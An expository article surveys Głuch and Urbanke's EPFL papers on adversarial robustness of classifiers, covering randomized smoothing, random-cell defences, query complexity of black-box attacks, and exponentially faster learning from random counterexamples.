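# Głuch and Urbanke's EPFL papers on learning from counterexamples and adversarial robustness

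## Adversarial examples and the cost of robustness

Grzegorz Głuch and Rüdiger Urbanke are computer scientists who wrote four theoretical papers between 2019 and 2023 on classifiers under attack. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as pictures into cats and aeroplanes. An attacker, or adversary, chooses or alters inputs so that the program sorts them wrongly. Both men were then at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Urbanke specialises in error-correcting codes, which let messages survive noisy channels, and his EPFL profile, *Rüdiger Urbanke*, lists the 2023 Claude E. Shannon Award among his prizes. Głuch did his doctorate at EPFL from 2018 to 2024, advised by Urbanke and Michael Kapralov. According to his website, he later moved to a postdoctoral post with the Simons Institute in Berkeley and to work that combines AI safety with cryptography.

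The four papers all appeared at conferences on machine learning and statistics, the first two of them a year or so after they went online:

- AISTATS 2020: Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, asked whether one can turn an accurate classifier into a robust one.
- ICML 2021: Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many questions an attacker must put to a classifier in order to attack it well.
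- NeurIPS 2021: Głuch and Urbanke, in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, compared learning from random examples with learning from counterexamples. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) had first posted it as *Adversarial Robustness: What fools you makes you stronger*.
- AISTATS 2023: Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples*, asked whether an adversary can prove that the inputs it hands over are genuine draws from the data.

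### Risk with and without an adversary

A program that tells cats from aeroplanes treats a picture as a list of n numbers, one or more for each pixel, and so as a point in n-dimensional space. A faint change to the picture moves the point a short way. In *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton (2024) reports that 4 of 2,000 faint random perturbations of an aeroplane picture made one such program answer wrongly, as did 83 of 2,000 stronger random perturbations of a cat picture. The program is stable by everyday standards, but some perturbations do fool it, and an attacker can search for them deliberately instead of drawing at random. Such a search can produce an adversarial example, a picture that looks to a person just like the original aeroplane but that the program labels "cat".

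Risk measures how often a classifier f fails on ordinary inputs, and adversarial risk measures how often an adversary can make it fail. Let X be a random input from the data distribution, which is the distribution of inputs that f receives in use. The risk, R(f), is the probability that f mislabels X. The adversarial risk, AR(f, r), is the probability that some shift of length at most r takes X to a point that f mislabels. Głuch and Urbanke use Euclidean length. Strictly, they compare f's label at the shifted point with the true label of the original input, which is equivalent as long as the shift is too short to move an input across the true boundary between the classes.

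A toy example shows how R(f) and AR(f, r) can differ. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, and the true label is negative below 5 and positive from 5 up. A classifier with its cut-off at 5.9 labels every input correctly, so R(f) = 0. Its error set, the points where it disagrees with the true labels, runs from 5 to 5.9, where there are no data. But an adversary with r = 0.5 can push every input between 6 and 6.4 into that set. Those inputs cover 0.4 of a total length of 8, so AR(f, 0.5) = 5%. A cut-off at 5 would reduce AR(f, 0.5) to zero, but a learner that counts only mistakes on real inputs has no reason to prefer 5 to 5.9.

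The adversarial risk equals the risk at r = 0 and never falls as r grows, so a low adversarial risk requires accuracy as well as robustness. No perturbation can change the output of a program that answers "cat" to everything, but the program misclassifies every aeroplane even without a perturbation, and those errors count towards its adversarial risk.

AR(f, r) describes the worst an adversary could do with complete knowledge of f and unlimited computing power. Real attackers differ in how much access they have. A white-box attacker has a full description of the classifier, which for a neural network means its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Głuch and Urbanke treat these as two ends of one scale, since a black-box attacker who can make unlimited queries eventually learns the whole function.

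### The price of accuracy alone

Learning theory has long had a standard estimate of how many training examples are needed to make R(f) small when there is no adversary. The estimate depends on how flexible the class of candidate classifiers is, which is usually measured by the VC-dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of all thresholds on a line, where everything from the threshold up is positive, has d = 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold makes the left one positive and the right one negative.

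In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner receives m independent random examples with their true labels. With high probability, it must return a classifier with risk at most ε, whatever the data distribution and whichever classifier in the class is the true one. Głuch and Urbanke recall that on the order of d/ε examples are enough, ignoring constant factors, and that some classes and distributions require that many. With d = 10, this means on the order of 1,000 examples for 1% error and 10,000 for 0.1%.

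The thresholds show where the 1/ε comes from. After m random examples, the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive example holds about 2/m of the probability on average, or about 1% after 200 examples, and any cut-off inside the gap fits all the examples. More generally, a learner needs about 1/ε random examples, on average, to find one mistake in a classifier of risk ε. In the separation theorem of the NeurIPS paper, the learner receives these mistakes directly, without having to draw random examples until one appears.

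Nothing in the PAC guarantee concerns adversarial risk: the cut-off at 5.9 meets it perfectly.

### Does robustness need more data?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable to attack: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes little data but an infeasible amount of computation, or researchers had not yet found the right algorithm.

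*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), supports the claim in its title with a task in which the data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each label, centred at θ and −θ. Each of the n coordinates of θ has a size of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, of order n^(1/4). A single labelled example is still enough for 99% accuracy. The learner multiplies that example with each new input, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and uses the sign of the sum to decide whether the two labels match. The signal contributes about n to the sum, with the correct sign, while the noise contributes only a small fraction of n.

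An adversary who can shift every coordinate by up to r can take about r · n · n^(1/4) off the total, because the template's coordinates have size about n^(1/4), mostly noise. This reduction exceeds n once r passes n^(−1/4). Averaging m examples shrinks the noise in the template by a factor of √m, and the attack fails once m reaches order r²√n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, however long it runs. With fewer than order r²√n/log n examples, its error under attack is nearly 50%. For a fixed r, robustness therefore requires about √n times as much data, or 100 times as much when n = 10,000, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

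The gap depends on the data, however. In a second task, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, the learner can round each coordinate to the nearer value. This removes small shifts, so one example is again enough. The authors offered this as a reason why robustness was easy to achieve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white. A network trained for robustness reached about 90% accuracy under attack there in 2018. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached only 47%, although it classified all the training pictures correctly even under attack.

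The extra data needed for robustness can be unlabeled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, and the stability part doesn't involve labels. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for Gaussian and binary tasks like those above that the gap in error between robust and ordinary models can widen with more data.

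An increase of √n in the number of examples is modest by the standards of learning theory. Bubeck and colleagues showed that if a robust classifier exists among N candidates, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to pick out one nearly as good. The Gaussian task has in effect about 2^n candidates, so order n examples are enough. But their method compares all the candidates, which is computationally infeasible when there are 2^n of them.

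### More computation, or less accuracy

The main question of the same paper was whether a cleverer method could avoid the search. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for one constructed task, no method in a broad family of algorithms can. A simple linear rule learns this task efficiently if only accuracy matters. A number of examples polynomial in n also contains enough information for a classifier that withstands large shifts. Yet no efficient "statistical query" algorithm, which uses only slightly inaccurate averages over the data and never single examples, finds a classifier that withstands even small shifts. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, both fit this description. To construct the task, Bubeck and colleagues hid two well-separated clusters in a randomly chosen subspace of Gaussian noise, and shaped them so that their averages,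 variances and many higher moments match those of the noise. An algorithm that works from averages then needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

The proof did not cover algorithms outside the family, such as nearest-neighbour rules, though the authors believed that the task would be hard for them too. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) largely removed this limitation with a new task that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results show that computation can be the obstacle, but because both tasks are artificial, it remains open whether computation is the obstacle for photographs.

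*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which no classifier is both robust and highly accurate. One coordinate of the input equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. A further n coordinates each have mean 3/√n in the direction of the label and noise with standard deviation 1. For n = 10,000 that mean is 0.03, too small to make any one coordinate useful, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who shifts each of these coordinates by 0.06 against the label reverses their means, and the average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time.

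Every other classifier for the task faces the same trade-off. Its accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its risk, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. A classifier that is 99% accurate therefore keeps at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one that is 96% accurate keeps at most 76%. A classifier that relies only on the single strong coordinate is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Even unlimited data would not remove the trade-off, because it comes from the distribution itself. It is harder to say how much of it applies to real pictures, since people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly.

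### Does robustness need larger models?

A model needs roughly as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as there are training examples to fit them all. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting them smoothly can take n times as many, where n is the input dimension. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the maximum rate at which the output changes with the input. If a model with P parameters fits m noisy examples with error below the noise level, then L is at least of order √(mn/P), up to logarithmic factors. With P = m, L is at least of order √n, and keeping L constant requires increasing P to about mn.

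The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any gently sloping function nearly constant over almost all inputs. The chance that one fixed function of slope L matches m random labels is therefore at most about exp(−mn/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) different functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, P must be at least about mn/L².

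Bubeck and Sellke used this to guess that good robust models for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had at most about one billion. They rightly called the comparison "highly speculative". The law relates slope to the fit on training data, and they said it was an open problem how either relates to adversarial risk. The law also assumes isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that on general data, on the order of m parameters may be enough. Later work has extended the law to the error measures common in classification, according to a literature review in *Does Order Matter* (2026).

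Limits on computation can also require larger models. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Such functions can be used to build a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. If the labels depend on such a string, a learner with unlimited time can work out the seed and store only that, but an efficient learner has to store the whole string. Masking the inputs with a second, longer string forces an efficient learner to store that string too if its model is to be robust, which makes the model even larger. The tasks are again constructions, and the paper leaves open whether real problems behave this way. In another of its tasks, a model with a constant number of parameters is robust to every attacker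 who runs in polynomial time, while robustness to unlimited attackers requires a far larger model.

Attacks on image classifiers still work, though the classifiers have changed a good deal since most of these results. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) made adversarial images using geometric masks inspired by hCAPTCHA puzzles. The images fooled classifiers about as often as existing attacks did, with much less computation, and transferred from one model to another. A single master's-level experiment cannot show how today's best-defended models would fare.

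### What the EPFL papers count

The four EPFL papers study what a defender needs for robustness, such as samples, counterexamples and access to a classifier that is already accurate, and what an attacker needs to mount an attack. None of them proves that a robust model must be larger. The attacker's needs matter because most of the hardness results above assume an adversary who knows the classifier completely. Głuch and Urbanke point out that even where no model can withstand such an adversary, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, it might still be possible to defend against one who can make only a limited number of queries.

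## Making an accurate classifier robust, and counting the attacker's queries

To build a robust classifier g from an accurate classifier f, the AISTATS paper extends an existing defence, randomized smoothing.

### Randomized smoothing and its failures

To label an input x, a smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs f on them and returns the most frequent label. A small shift of x barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the result only where the vote was close. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated the exact radius within which no shift can change the result. With two classes, if f gives the winning label to a fraction p of the copies, this radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of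 standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

On ImageNet, their smoothed network was correct and provably stable against shifts of length 0.5 for 49% of the pictures, and against shifts of length 3 for 12%. A shift of length 1 can change ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255. More noise can make the network provably stable against larger shifts, but it lowers accuracy. Without an attack, the network was right 67% of the time at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

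The radius depends on how f labels noisy inputs, and a low R(f) does not constrain those labels. Głuch and Urbanke illustrate this with two discs of radius 1 in the plane, a negative one centred at (−2, 0) and a positive one centred at (2, 0). If f labels the left disc negative and the rest of the plane positive, then R(f) = 0. But with σ = 1.5, a noisy copy of the left disc's centre stays inside the disc only 20% of the time, and copies of the disc's other points stay inside even less often. The smoothed classifier therefore labels the whole plane positive, and its risk is 1/2.

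Although the example is contrived, the effect is general. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues proved that smoothing shrinks decision regions, which hurts some classes more than others, and that training on noisy data does not necessarily fix this.

Smoothing would work on the two-disc example if it ignored noisy copies that land where there are no data. Głuch and Urbanke built a second task on which this version also fails. One class occupies a small, dense ball and very many sparse balls arranged around it. The classifier f mislabels only the central ball, which holds at most e^(−0.01n) of the probability, or 0.005% for n = 1,000. Each outer ball is closer to the centre than to any other outer ball, and the central ball is dense enough to decide the vote in all of them, so the smoothed classifier mislabels at least 25% of the inputs.

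Practitioners handle the problem differently, by putting a denoiser in front of f. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that plain smoothing requires a classifier trained on noisy inputs, whereas a denoiser cleans each noisy copy first, so practitioners can use an existing classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, with state-of-the-art results in this role. The certified radius still depends on the vote at each input, so R(f) alone does not determine it.

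### Cutting space into random cells

Głuch and Urbanke wanted a guarantee that follows from R(f), so they cut space at random into small cells and gave every point in a cell the label that f gives to most of the data there.

Suppose first that the two classes are at least Δ apart and every cell has a diameter below Δ. Then no cell contains data from both classes, so g mislabels a cell only if f mislabels at least half of the data in it. Therefore R(g) ≤ 2R(f). Each of f's mistakes affects the vote only in its own cell, whereas in the example with the dense central ball, a few mistakes could make the vote wrong in any number of places.

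Real classes may come closer than Δ in places. Let Sep(x) be the smallest probability mass that one must remove to leave the two classes at least x apart. In the earlier toy example, with data from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, Sep(x) is zero for every x up to 2. The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach is Sep(2r). If two points of different classes lie less than 2r apart, an adversary can move both to the same place, and a classifier can give that place only one label.

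The random cut is what makes g robust. A shift of length r can change g's label only if a cell wall lies within r of the input. Data might crowd around walls at fixed positions, but when the defender places the grid at random, every input has the same small chance of lying near a wall. For cubes of diameter Δ, this chance is at most 2·n^1.5·r/Δ. A second method, ball carving, cuts out balls of one random radius around a net of centres, taken in random order, and brings the chance down to order n·r/Δ. If α stands for this chance, then Δ is of order n·r/α, and on average over the random cuts

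AR(g, r) ≤ 2·Sep(n·r/α) + 2R(f) + O(α).

The three terms cover classes that lie too close together, mistakes of f, and inputs near a wall.

The guarantee holds only for very small shifts. With n = 100, classes 0.5 apart and cubes of diameter just under 0.5, r can be at most about 0.0000125 to keep the chance of a nearby wall at 5%. The best possible classifier has no adversarial risk up to r = 0.25, which is 20,000 times as far. Ball carving does not help at n = 100, because the constants in its proof cancel its advantage until n reaches about 150.

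If the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension n′ that does not bend too sharply, n′ replaces the full dimension n in the bound, and the defender does not need to know n′. One of the paper's examples has two crossing circles in a space of any dimension, and its guarantee does not depend on n. Pictures probably fill far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, though there is no simple way to tell how many.

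The method also needs unlabelled data. The defender runs f on these inputs to find the majority label in each cell, so every cell that matters must contain several of them. With Q cells, this takes on the order of Q/R(f) inputs, times logarithmic factors. The unit cube divides into about (2√n)^n cubes of diameter 0.5. For n = 2 that is 8 cells, and several thousand inputs are enough if R(f) is 1%. For n = 100 it is 20^100 cells, or about 10^130. Cells without data can be ignored, so low-dimensional data would again make the task much easier.

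Głuch and Urbanke also consider drawing points uniformly from the cell instead of from the data, a shortcut that requires only access to f. They could not prove a guarantee for it, because f may take any value where there are no data.

### Query complexity

In the ICML paper, Głuch and Urbanke restrict the attacker instead. The attacker may submit q inputs to f, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and sees only the labels. The attacker must then commit to a perturbation, a rule that moves every possible input by at most r. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker do at least half of AR(f, r), the possible damage, with 99% probability over the random training set.

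This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. Only the training set and any random choices made during training are secret. If the attacker knew those too, he could repeat the training, obtain f exactly and attack it without queries.

The attacker has q queries for the whole distribution, not for each picture. Głuch and Urbanke had in mind attackers who use their queries to label training data for a substitute network and then attack the substitute. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, had already defined the query complexity of an adversary, but they let the number of queries grow with the number of points under attack. Their attacker also had to be perfect, finding an adversarial example wherever one exists.

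Głuch and Urbanke's central theorem is a counting argument. Suppose that any single perturbation, chosen in advance, works against the trained classifier with probability at most s. With q yes/no answers, an attacker can end up in at most 2^q different situations and so chooses among at most 2^q perturbations. Between them, these work with probability at most 2^q·s. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs 2^q·s ≥ 0.99, and therefore

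q ≥ log₂(0.99/s).

If each fixed perturbation works against only one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke put this in terms of entropy, saying that an attack takes more queries when the decision boundary is less predictable.

The argument assumes that each answer carries only one bit. Many services return scores or probabilities, which reveal more. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger than those that use only labels. For language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a related lower bound on the number of queries, which is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks.

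### Nearest neighbours and straight lines

The theorem gives a strong result for the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke place the two classes on two long parallel intervals, a distance z apart, with about one training example per unit of length. The attacker may move inputs by z/10. Moving an input this far straight towards the other interval succeeds only where the gap between training examples on its own interval is longer than about 1.8z. For z = 3, about one gap in 200 is that long. These gaps occur independently, so finding one doesn't help the attacker find the next, and the attacker has to search the whole length. With m training examples, this takes at least order m queries. The theorem applies to attackers who want nearly all of the possible damage rather than half of it, and its extension to higher dimensions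 is a conjecture.

A straight line fitted to the same data would be far easier to map. Two binary searches find two points on the line, so Głuch and Urbanke expect a constant number of queries to be enough however large m is, though they don't prove this.

A support vector machine, which picks the line with the widest margin, would be safer here than nearest neighbours. Once m is large, it would run the line almost exactly midway between the intervals, so its adversarial risk at z/10 would be zero and the attacker's queries would be useless. Query complexity measures how well a classifier's weaknesses are hidden, so it has to be read together with AR(f, r), which measures how large they are.

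### Concentric spheres

The paper's other main example comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. After training on 50 million examples, a standard neural network labelled 20 million test points without a mistake. A search along the inner sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, whereas the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

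This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever equator one chooses. A cap that covers 1% of the inner sphere therefore starts only about 2.3/√n from the equator, or 0.10 for n = 500. Gilmer and colleagues showed that the cap is the best case, since no other error set of the same size is farther, on average, from points on the sphere.

The cap example suggests that Głuch and Urbanke were too pessimistic about the factor n in their AISTATS bound. They argued that on the spheres, for fixed levels of risk and adversarial risk, no classifier can withstand shifts longer than order 1/n, which would make their method optimal up to a constant. But with r = 1/√n, an adversary can push only about 9% of the inner sphere into the 1% cap. Some classifiers with constant risk therefore tolerate shifts of order 1/√n, so a better method may exist.

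Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler "quadratic" network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. The boundary is perfect if each of its 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on one million examples, 325 coefficients lay outside this range. The estimated risk was still only about 10^−20, because the errors in the coefficients cancel out on a typical input, but an attacker can look for atypical inputs. With 50 million examples, the same network learned a perfect boundary, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. The task itself therefore does not prevent robustness.

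To bound the number of queries, Głuch and Urbanke analysed a simplified model in which all the errors fill a single cap, pointing in a random direction. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Many points can be moved into either of two perpendicular caps but not into both at once, so a perturbation that is nearly optimal for one cap cannot be nearly optimal for the other. Any fixed perturbation is therefore nearly optimal for only an exponentially small share of the possible caps, and the counting argument gives a lower bound of order n queries, again for attackers who want nearly all the damage. For half the damage, order n queries are enough. The attacker queries random points, averages the ones that f gets wrong, and pushes every input in the direction of that average.

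Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the real network's errors, which are more complicated than caps, are at least as hard to attack. For errors made up of several caps, their bounds depend on a further unproved statement, the "Cap conjecture". They also expect order n² queries to be enough for an attack, because an ellipsoid has order n² parameters. For n = 500, ignoring constants, the number of queries needed would then be between 500 and 250,000.

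### How much protection accuracy gives

Another bound in the ICML paper uses only the classifier's accuracy, and Głuch and Urbanke present it as an answer to the tension between accuracy and robustness. Suppose that training almost always produces a classifier with risk at most ρ and adversarial risk at least η. Suppose also that for any given point within r of the data, the chance that the trained classifier gets it wrong is at most C·ρ. A perturbation chosen in advance then moves only about C·ρ of the probability into the error set on average, so it rarely achieves η/2. The counting argument gives

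q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cρ)).

With η = 1/2 and C = 1, an attacker needs at least 5 queries at a risk of 1%, and at least 18 at a risk of one in a million. For the quadratic network, with ρ about 10^−20, the minimum is 64. Each halving of the risk adds one query. Głuch and Urbanke take η to be about 1/2 at r = 0.18, but Gilmer and colleagues report that distance for their standard network, not the quadratic one. The effect on the bound is small, since even η = 0.05 would lower it by only 3.

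The constant C matters more, and its value is an assumption. With C = 1,000, the bound drops to 54. The bound vanishes when C·ρ is close to 1, as it is in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. There, the attacker knows without any queries that shifting the weak coordinates against the label will fool a classifier that averages them, so points near the data are almost certain to be misclassified. High accuracy helps only if separate training runs produce errors in different places. Attacks through substitute networks work because separately trained networks often share their errors, so C may well be large for photographs.

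Even taken at face value, 64 queries is a low barrier. *DeltaBound Attack* (2022) treats about 1,000 queries as a low budget, and according to *You Only Query Once* (2021), earlier black-box attacks usually queried the same image thousands of times or more. These budgets are for one image, while Głuch and Urbanke's attacker makes one set of queries for the whole distribution.

Głuch and Urbanke also assume the best possible attacker, and real attacks fall well short of that. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports on a label-only attack with about 600, 2,800 and 10,900 queries per input. For one classifier, random noise of a fixed size had already changed the label of 28 inputs. Even with the most queries, the smallest label-changing perturbation the attack found was larger than that noise for 18 to 22 of them. High query counts in practice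 may therefore be due as much to inefficient attacks as to strong classifiers.

### A defence for any classifier

In the ICML paper, Głuch and Urbanke reuse the random cells of the AISTATS paper to add entropy to any classifier. An attacker could aim for the cell walls if it knew where they were, but without knowing the random cut it has to find them by querying. The cells come from a method related to ball carving, in which two points at distance r fall into different cells with probability at most of order √n·r/Δ. The factor is √n instead of n because the attacker tries one point at a time, so g no longer has to be constant on the whole ball around each input.

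A defender can keep this probability from growing by drawing a new cut after every query, but has to multiply it by k if the same cut is used for k queries. If the classes lie Δ apart, an attacker therefore needs at least order Δ/(√n·r) queries, whatever learning algorithm produced f, and the defence at most doubles the risk.

For n = 100 and Δ = 0.5, and ignoring constants, protection against 1,000 queries extends only to shifts of about 0.00005. For 10,000 queries, that falls to 0.000005. The defender also still needs enough data to find the majority label in each cell. Głuch and Urbanke hoped for a much stronger defence, one that runs efficiently with only black-box access to f and forces the attacker to make a number of queries exponential in n. They wrote that such a defence "would arguably solve the adversarial robustness problem".

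## Learning from counterexamples with exponentially fewer queries

In the NeurIPS paper, the learner proposes a classifier, and a teacher who knows the true labels replies with an input that the classifier gets wrong. Głuch and Urbanke proved that with such a teacher, the number of examples needed to reach error ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε), whereas with random examples it can grow in proportion to 1/ε.

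### EQ-learning

In an equivalence query (EQ), the learner proposes a classifier f and in effect asks whether it is equivalent to the true classifier h. The learner knows the class H that contains h, but not h itself or the data distribution D. If the risk R(f) is 0, the teacher answers "yes". Otherwise, the teacher returns a counterexample drawn at random from D restricted to the error set of f. Because there are only two labels, the learner can infer the counterexample's true label. An algorithm EQ-learns H if, for every h in H and every D, it returns a classifier with risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of queries that does not depend on h or D. The classifiers it proposes and returns need not belong to H.

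Learning a threshold on a line shows how much random counterexamples can help. The learner starts by labelling everything positive, so its errors are the true negatives, and the teacher returns one of them at random. The learner moves its cut-off to just above that point, which leaves only the negatives further up as errors, and asks again. Because each counterexample is drawn at random from the remaining errors, it halves the risk on average. Ten counterexamples bring the expected risk below 0.1%, whereas a PAC learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to do the same. The method works for any distribution, even one the learner doesn't know.

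Dana Angluin's original 1988 model is harder on the learner, because the teacher may choose any counterexample, including the least helpful one, and the learner may propose only members of the class. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with n points and n classifiers, each labeling exactly one point positive. If the teacher always returns the point that the learner has just proposed as positive, each reply rules out only one candidate, and the learner may need n − 1 queries. A teacher who picks uniformly at random from the error set reveals the answer half the time, because a wrong proposal mislabels only two points, its own positive point and the true one. If the learner may propose a classifier outside the class, it can label every point negative, and the only possible counterexample is then the true positive point.

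Angluin and Dohrn studied random counterexamples in 2017, for finite classes and a distribution known to the learner. They showed that log₂ N queries are enough, on average, to identify one of N candidates exactly. According to Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, Angluin and Dohrn also showed that no bound on the number of queries can depend on the VC-dimension alone. For example, finding the exact cut-off of a threshold on N equally likely points takes order log N queries, although d = 1. Chase and colleagues replaced log₂ N with twice the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that predicts labels one at a time. For thresholds on the whole real line, that number is infinite. EQ-learning avoids the problem by requiring only risk ε, so the learner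 doesn't have to distinguish between candidates that disagree with h on very few inputs.

The closest predecessor is a 2002 paper by Bshouty and Gavinsky. Their teacher is the same as in EQ-learning, but the learner must reach an error smaller than 1 over any polynomial in the input size. They proved that every PAC-learnable class can also be learned to this standard. Głuch and Urbanke started from their technique, but found that applying it directly gives a bound no better than d/ε.

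### The theorem and the idea behind it

The separation theorem states that for every class of VC-dimension d, every distribution and every ε below 1/32, an EQ-learner needs at most

O((d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε))

queries, with logarithms to base 2. In PAC learning, the worst case is of order d/ε.

Suppose the learner has a classifier h₁ with risk η. It asks for on the order of d counterexamples to h₁ and finds a member h₂ of the class that fits them all. By the ordinary PAC bound, h₂ is wrong on at most half of h₁'s error set. A classifier that used h₂ on that error set and h₁ everywhere else would have risk at most η/2. Repeating this log(1/ε) times would reduce the risk to ε with on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries.

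The learner cannot build this combination because it doesn't know where h₁ errs. If it did, it could reverse h₁'s labels there and make no mistakes. The threshold learner avoids this problem because moving its cut-off up to a known negative never creates a new error. In general, though, h₂ may be wrong in many places where h₁ was right.

### A vote with limits

Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm instead builds a long sequence of classifiers from H and proposes labeling each input by the sign of their vote. In each round, the learner asks for counterexamples to the current proposal and looks for a new member of H that fits them. Given enough counterexamples, the new member is wrong on at most 1/16 of the inputs that the proposal mislabels, so it votes for the correct label on nearly all of them.

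The inputs that the vote already gets right are harder to protect, because the teacher never returns them. A new member could mislabel all of them and still fit its training data. The learner therefore also proposes, for each possible size v of the vote, a classifier with the labels flipped on all inputs whose vote is v or −v. The inputs in this group that the vote labelled correctly are now mislabelled, so the teacher returns a sample of them. Since the new member has to fit these samples too, it errs on at most 1/16 of the correctly labelled inputs in every group of reasonable size.

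A plain majority vote would still fail, because some region could collect so many wrong votes that later votes could not overturn them. The algorithm therefore clips the running total to the interval from −B to B. The first classifier contributes +1 or −1 and each later one +2 or −2. If the true label is positive and the first nine classifiers get it wrong, the unclipped total is −17 and needs nine correct votes to become positive. With B = 5, the total stops at −5 and needs only three.

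In the proof, given in full in the preprint, Głuch and Urbanke place every input on a line according to how far its vote leans towards the wrong label. In each round, at least 15/16 of the probability mass on wrongly labelled inputs moves two steps towards the correct side, while at most 1/16 of each sizeable group of correctly labelled inputs moves two steps the other way. After on the order of B³ rounds, the probability mass left on the wrong side is below ε.

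### Where the ninth power comes from

The algorithm sets B to about 2·log(1/ε′), where ε′ = ε/(10⁵·log⁴(1/ε)) is a stricter target that allows for losses in the proof. B is therefore of order log(1/ε), and the exponent comes from counting powers of B.

The number of rounds contributes three factors of B. The proof tracks a quantity W, which is the risk plus a small allowance for inputs whose vote is only narrowly correct. In each round, either W shrinks by a fraction of order 1/B, or the wrong votes move at least one step closer to zero on average. The second case can't happen more than B times in a row, because no vote is larger than B. Halving W therefore takes order B² rounds, and W has to halve order B times.

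Each round needs counterexamples to on the order of B classifiers, one for each size of vote, which contributes a fourth factor of B. The remaining four factors come from the number of counterexamples needed per classifier. The proof treats a correct group as sizeable if its probability is at least 1/B⁴ of the current risk. When the learner flips its labels on such a group, only about one in 2B⁴ counterexamples may come from that group, so the learner needs on the order of d·B⁴ counterexamples to be sure of getting on the order of d from the group.

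This makes d·B⁸ in all. The ninth power is there only to keep the formula short. To make a failure unlikely in any of the roughly B⁴ steps, each sample has to be larger by a term of order log log(1/ε), and Głuch and Urbanke cover this term by multiplying the whole bound by log(1/ε). Their proof actually gives the stronger bound

O((d + log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) · log⁸(1/ε)).

Głuch and Urbanke didn't try to optimise the power of log(1/ε), and they believe the true order is d·log(1/ε). They write that a better analysis might lower the exponent, but that getting below d·log²(1/ε) would probably take a new algorithm. Five years later, Braverman and colleagues still cite the result only as a power of log(1/ε), without giving a smaller exponent.

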